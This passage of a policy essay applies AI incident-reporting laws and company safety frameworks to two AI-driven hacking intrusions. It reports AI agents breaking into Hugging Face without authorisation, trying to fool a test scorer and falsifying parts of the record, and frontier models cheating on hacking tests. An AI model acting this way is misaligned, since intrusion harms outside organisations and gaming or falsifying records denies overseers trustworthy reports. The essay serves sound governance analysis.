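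Google DeepMind sorts its thresholds by cause more clearly than the other two companies do. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has misuse thresholds for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, and separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and for "instrumental reasoning", meaning the ability to undermine human control. Crossing a misuse threshold mainly leads to tighter security for the weights and a safety review before release. For the second group, the review can also cover large-scale use inside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI, shows why reviewing internal use matters. The framework restricts release and use but does not set a level at which training must stop.

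### Applying the rules to both intrusions

Several of these rules did not exist, or did not bind the company concerned, at the time of the intrusions. The table treats each rule as if it had been in force and had applied to both intrusions.

| Rule | 2025 Claude campaign | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | No report, since people supervised the attack and no known harm was large enough | Probably no report, though the rule on deception is arguable | No, apart from New York's filing rule |
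| EU AI Act and code of practice | Report only if the harm to property, infrastructure or rights was serious enough | The same | The law allows withdrawal, and the code requires a stop if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably no report, because it was misuse with no known damage of $100 million | Probably no report, because of the exclusion for testing | No, but officials could order a model's shutdown after a reportable event |
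| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High at most, so stronger safeguards | Arguably Critical, so a halt | Yes, at Critical |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | No pause, because it had no threshold for hacking | The same | Yes, over weapons or AI research |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Possibly a review for hacking ability | Possibly reviews for hacking ability and for undermining control | No set level |

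SB 53's rule on deception is the most uncertain entry. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some falsified parts of the record. The law exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exemption may not apply. OpenAI could reply that the scorer was not part of its controls or monitoring, and that cheating on a test does not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

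Small changes to the facts would alter several of the answers. If the same agents had attacked Hugging Face while working for an ordinary customer, the Kill Switch Act would probably have applied, and officials could have ordered a shutdown. If GTG-1002 had given a single order and left Claude to do $2 billion of property damage by itself, California would have required a report. Neither change would have led to a halt to training under American law.

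### How high the bar for reporting should be

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered more incidents. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request ...". Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the bill, wrote after OpenAI's disclosure that this version would have made the company report the intrusion. Booth quotes him as saying that the law shouldn't give companies a choice about reporting. Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for a final version that lets companies hide such events.

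Bores has a good point about the definition, though New York's law was not yet in force in July. The earlier list included unauthorised use of a model, so it might also have covered the 2025 campaign. But incident reports go to officials, and California and New York both exempt them from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries. The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from a report under either law.

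California's legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that the threshold for reporting is now so high that companies will report only the most grievous incidents.

There are reasons to set a high bar. California's legislators wanted warning of serious risks without burdening smaller companies. OpenAI says the even higher bar in its own framework gives the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. Minor misbehaviour is also common. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates of 8 to 14%. At those rates, a developer that ran 20,000 agents would have 1,600 to 2,800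 cases to report from a single test, and officials could easily overlook any serious ones.

This is a good reason to leave out harmless cheating, but not to wait until somebody dies. A state could instead require a report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. That rule would require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, but not of thousands of agents cheating inside a sealed test. It would also cover the spying campaign, which a developer could report before anyone had worked out who chose the target. A report is much less of a burden on a company than a halt, so it makes sense to require one on much weaker evidence.
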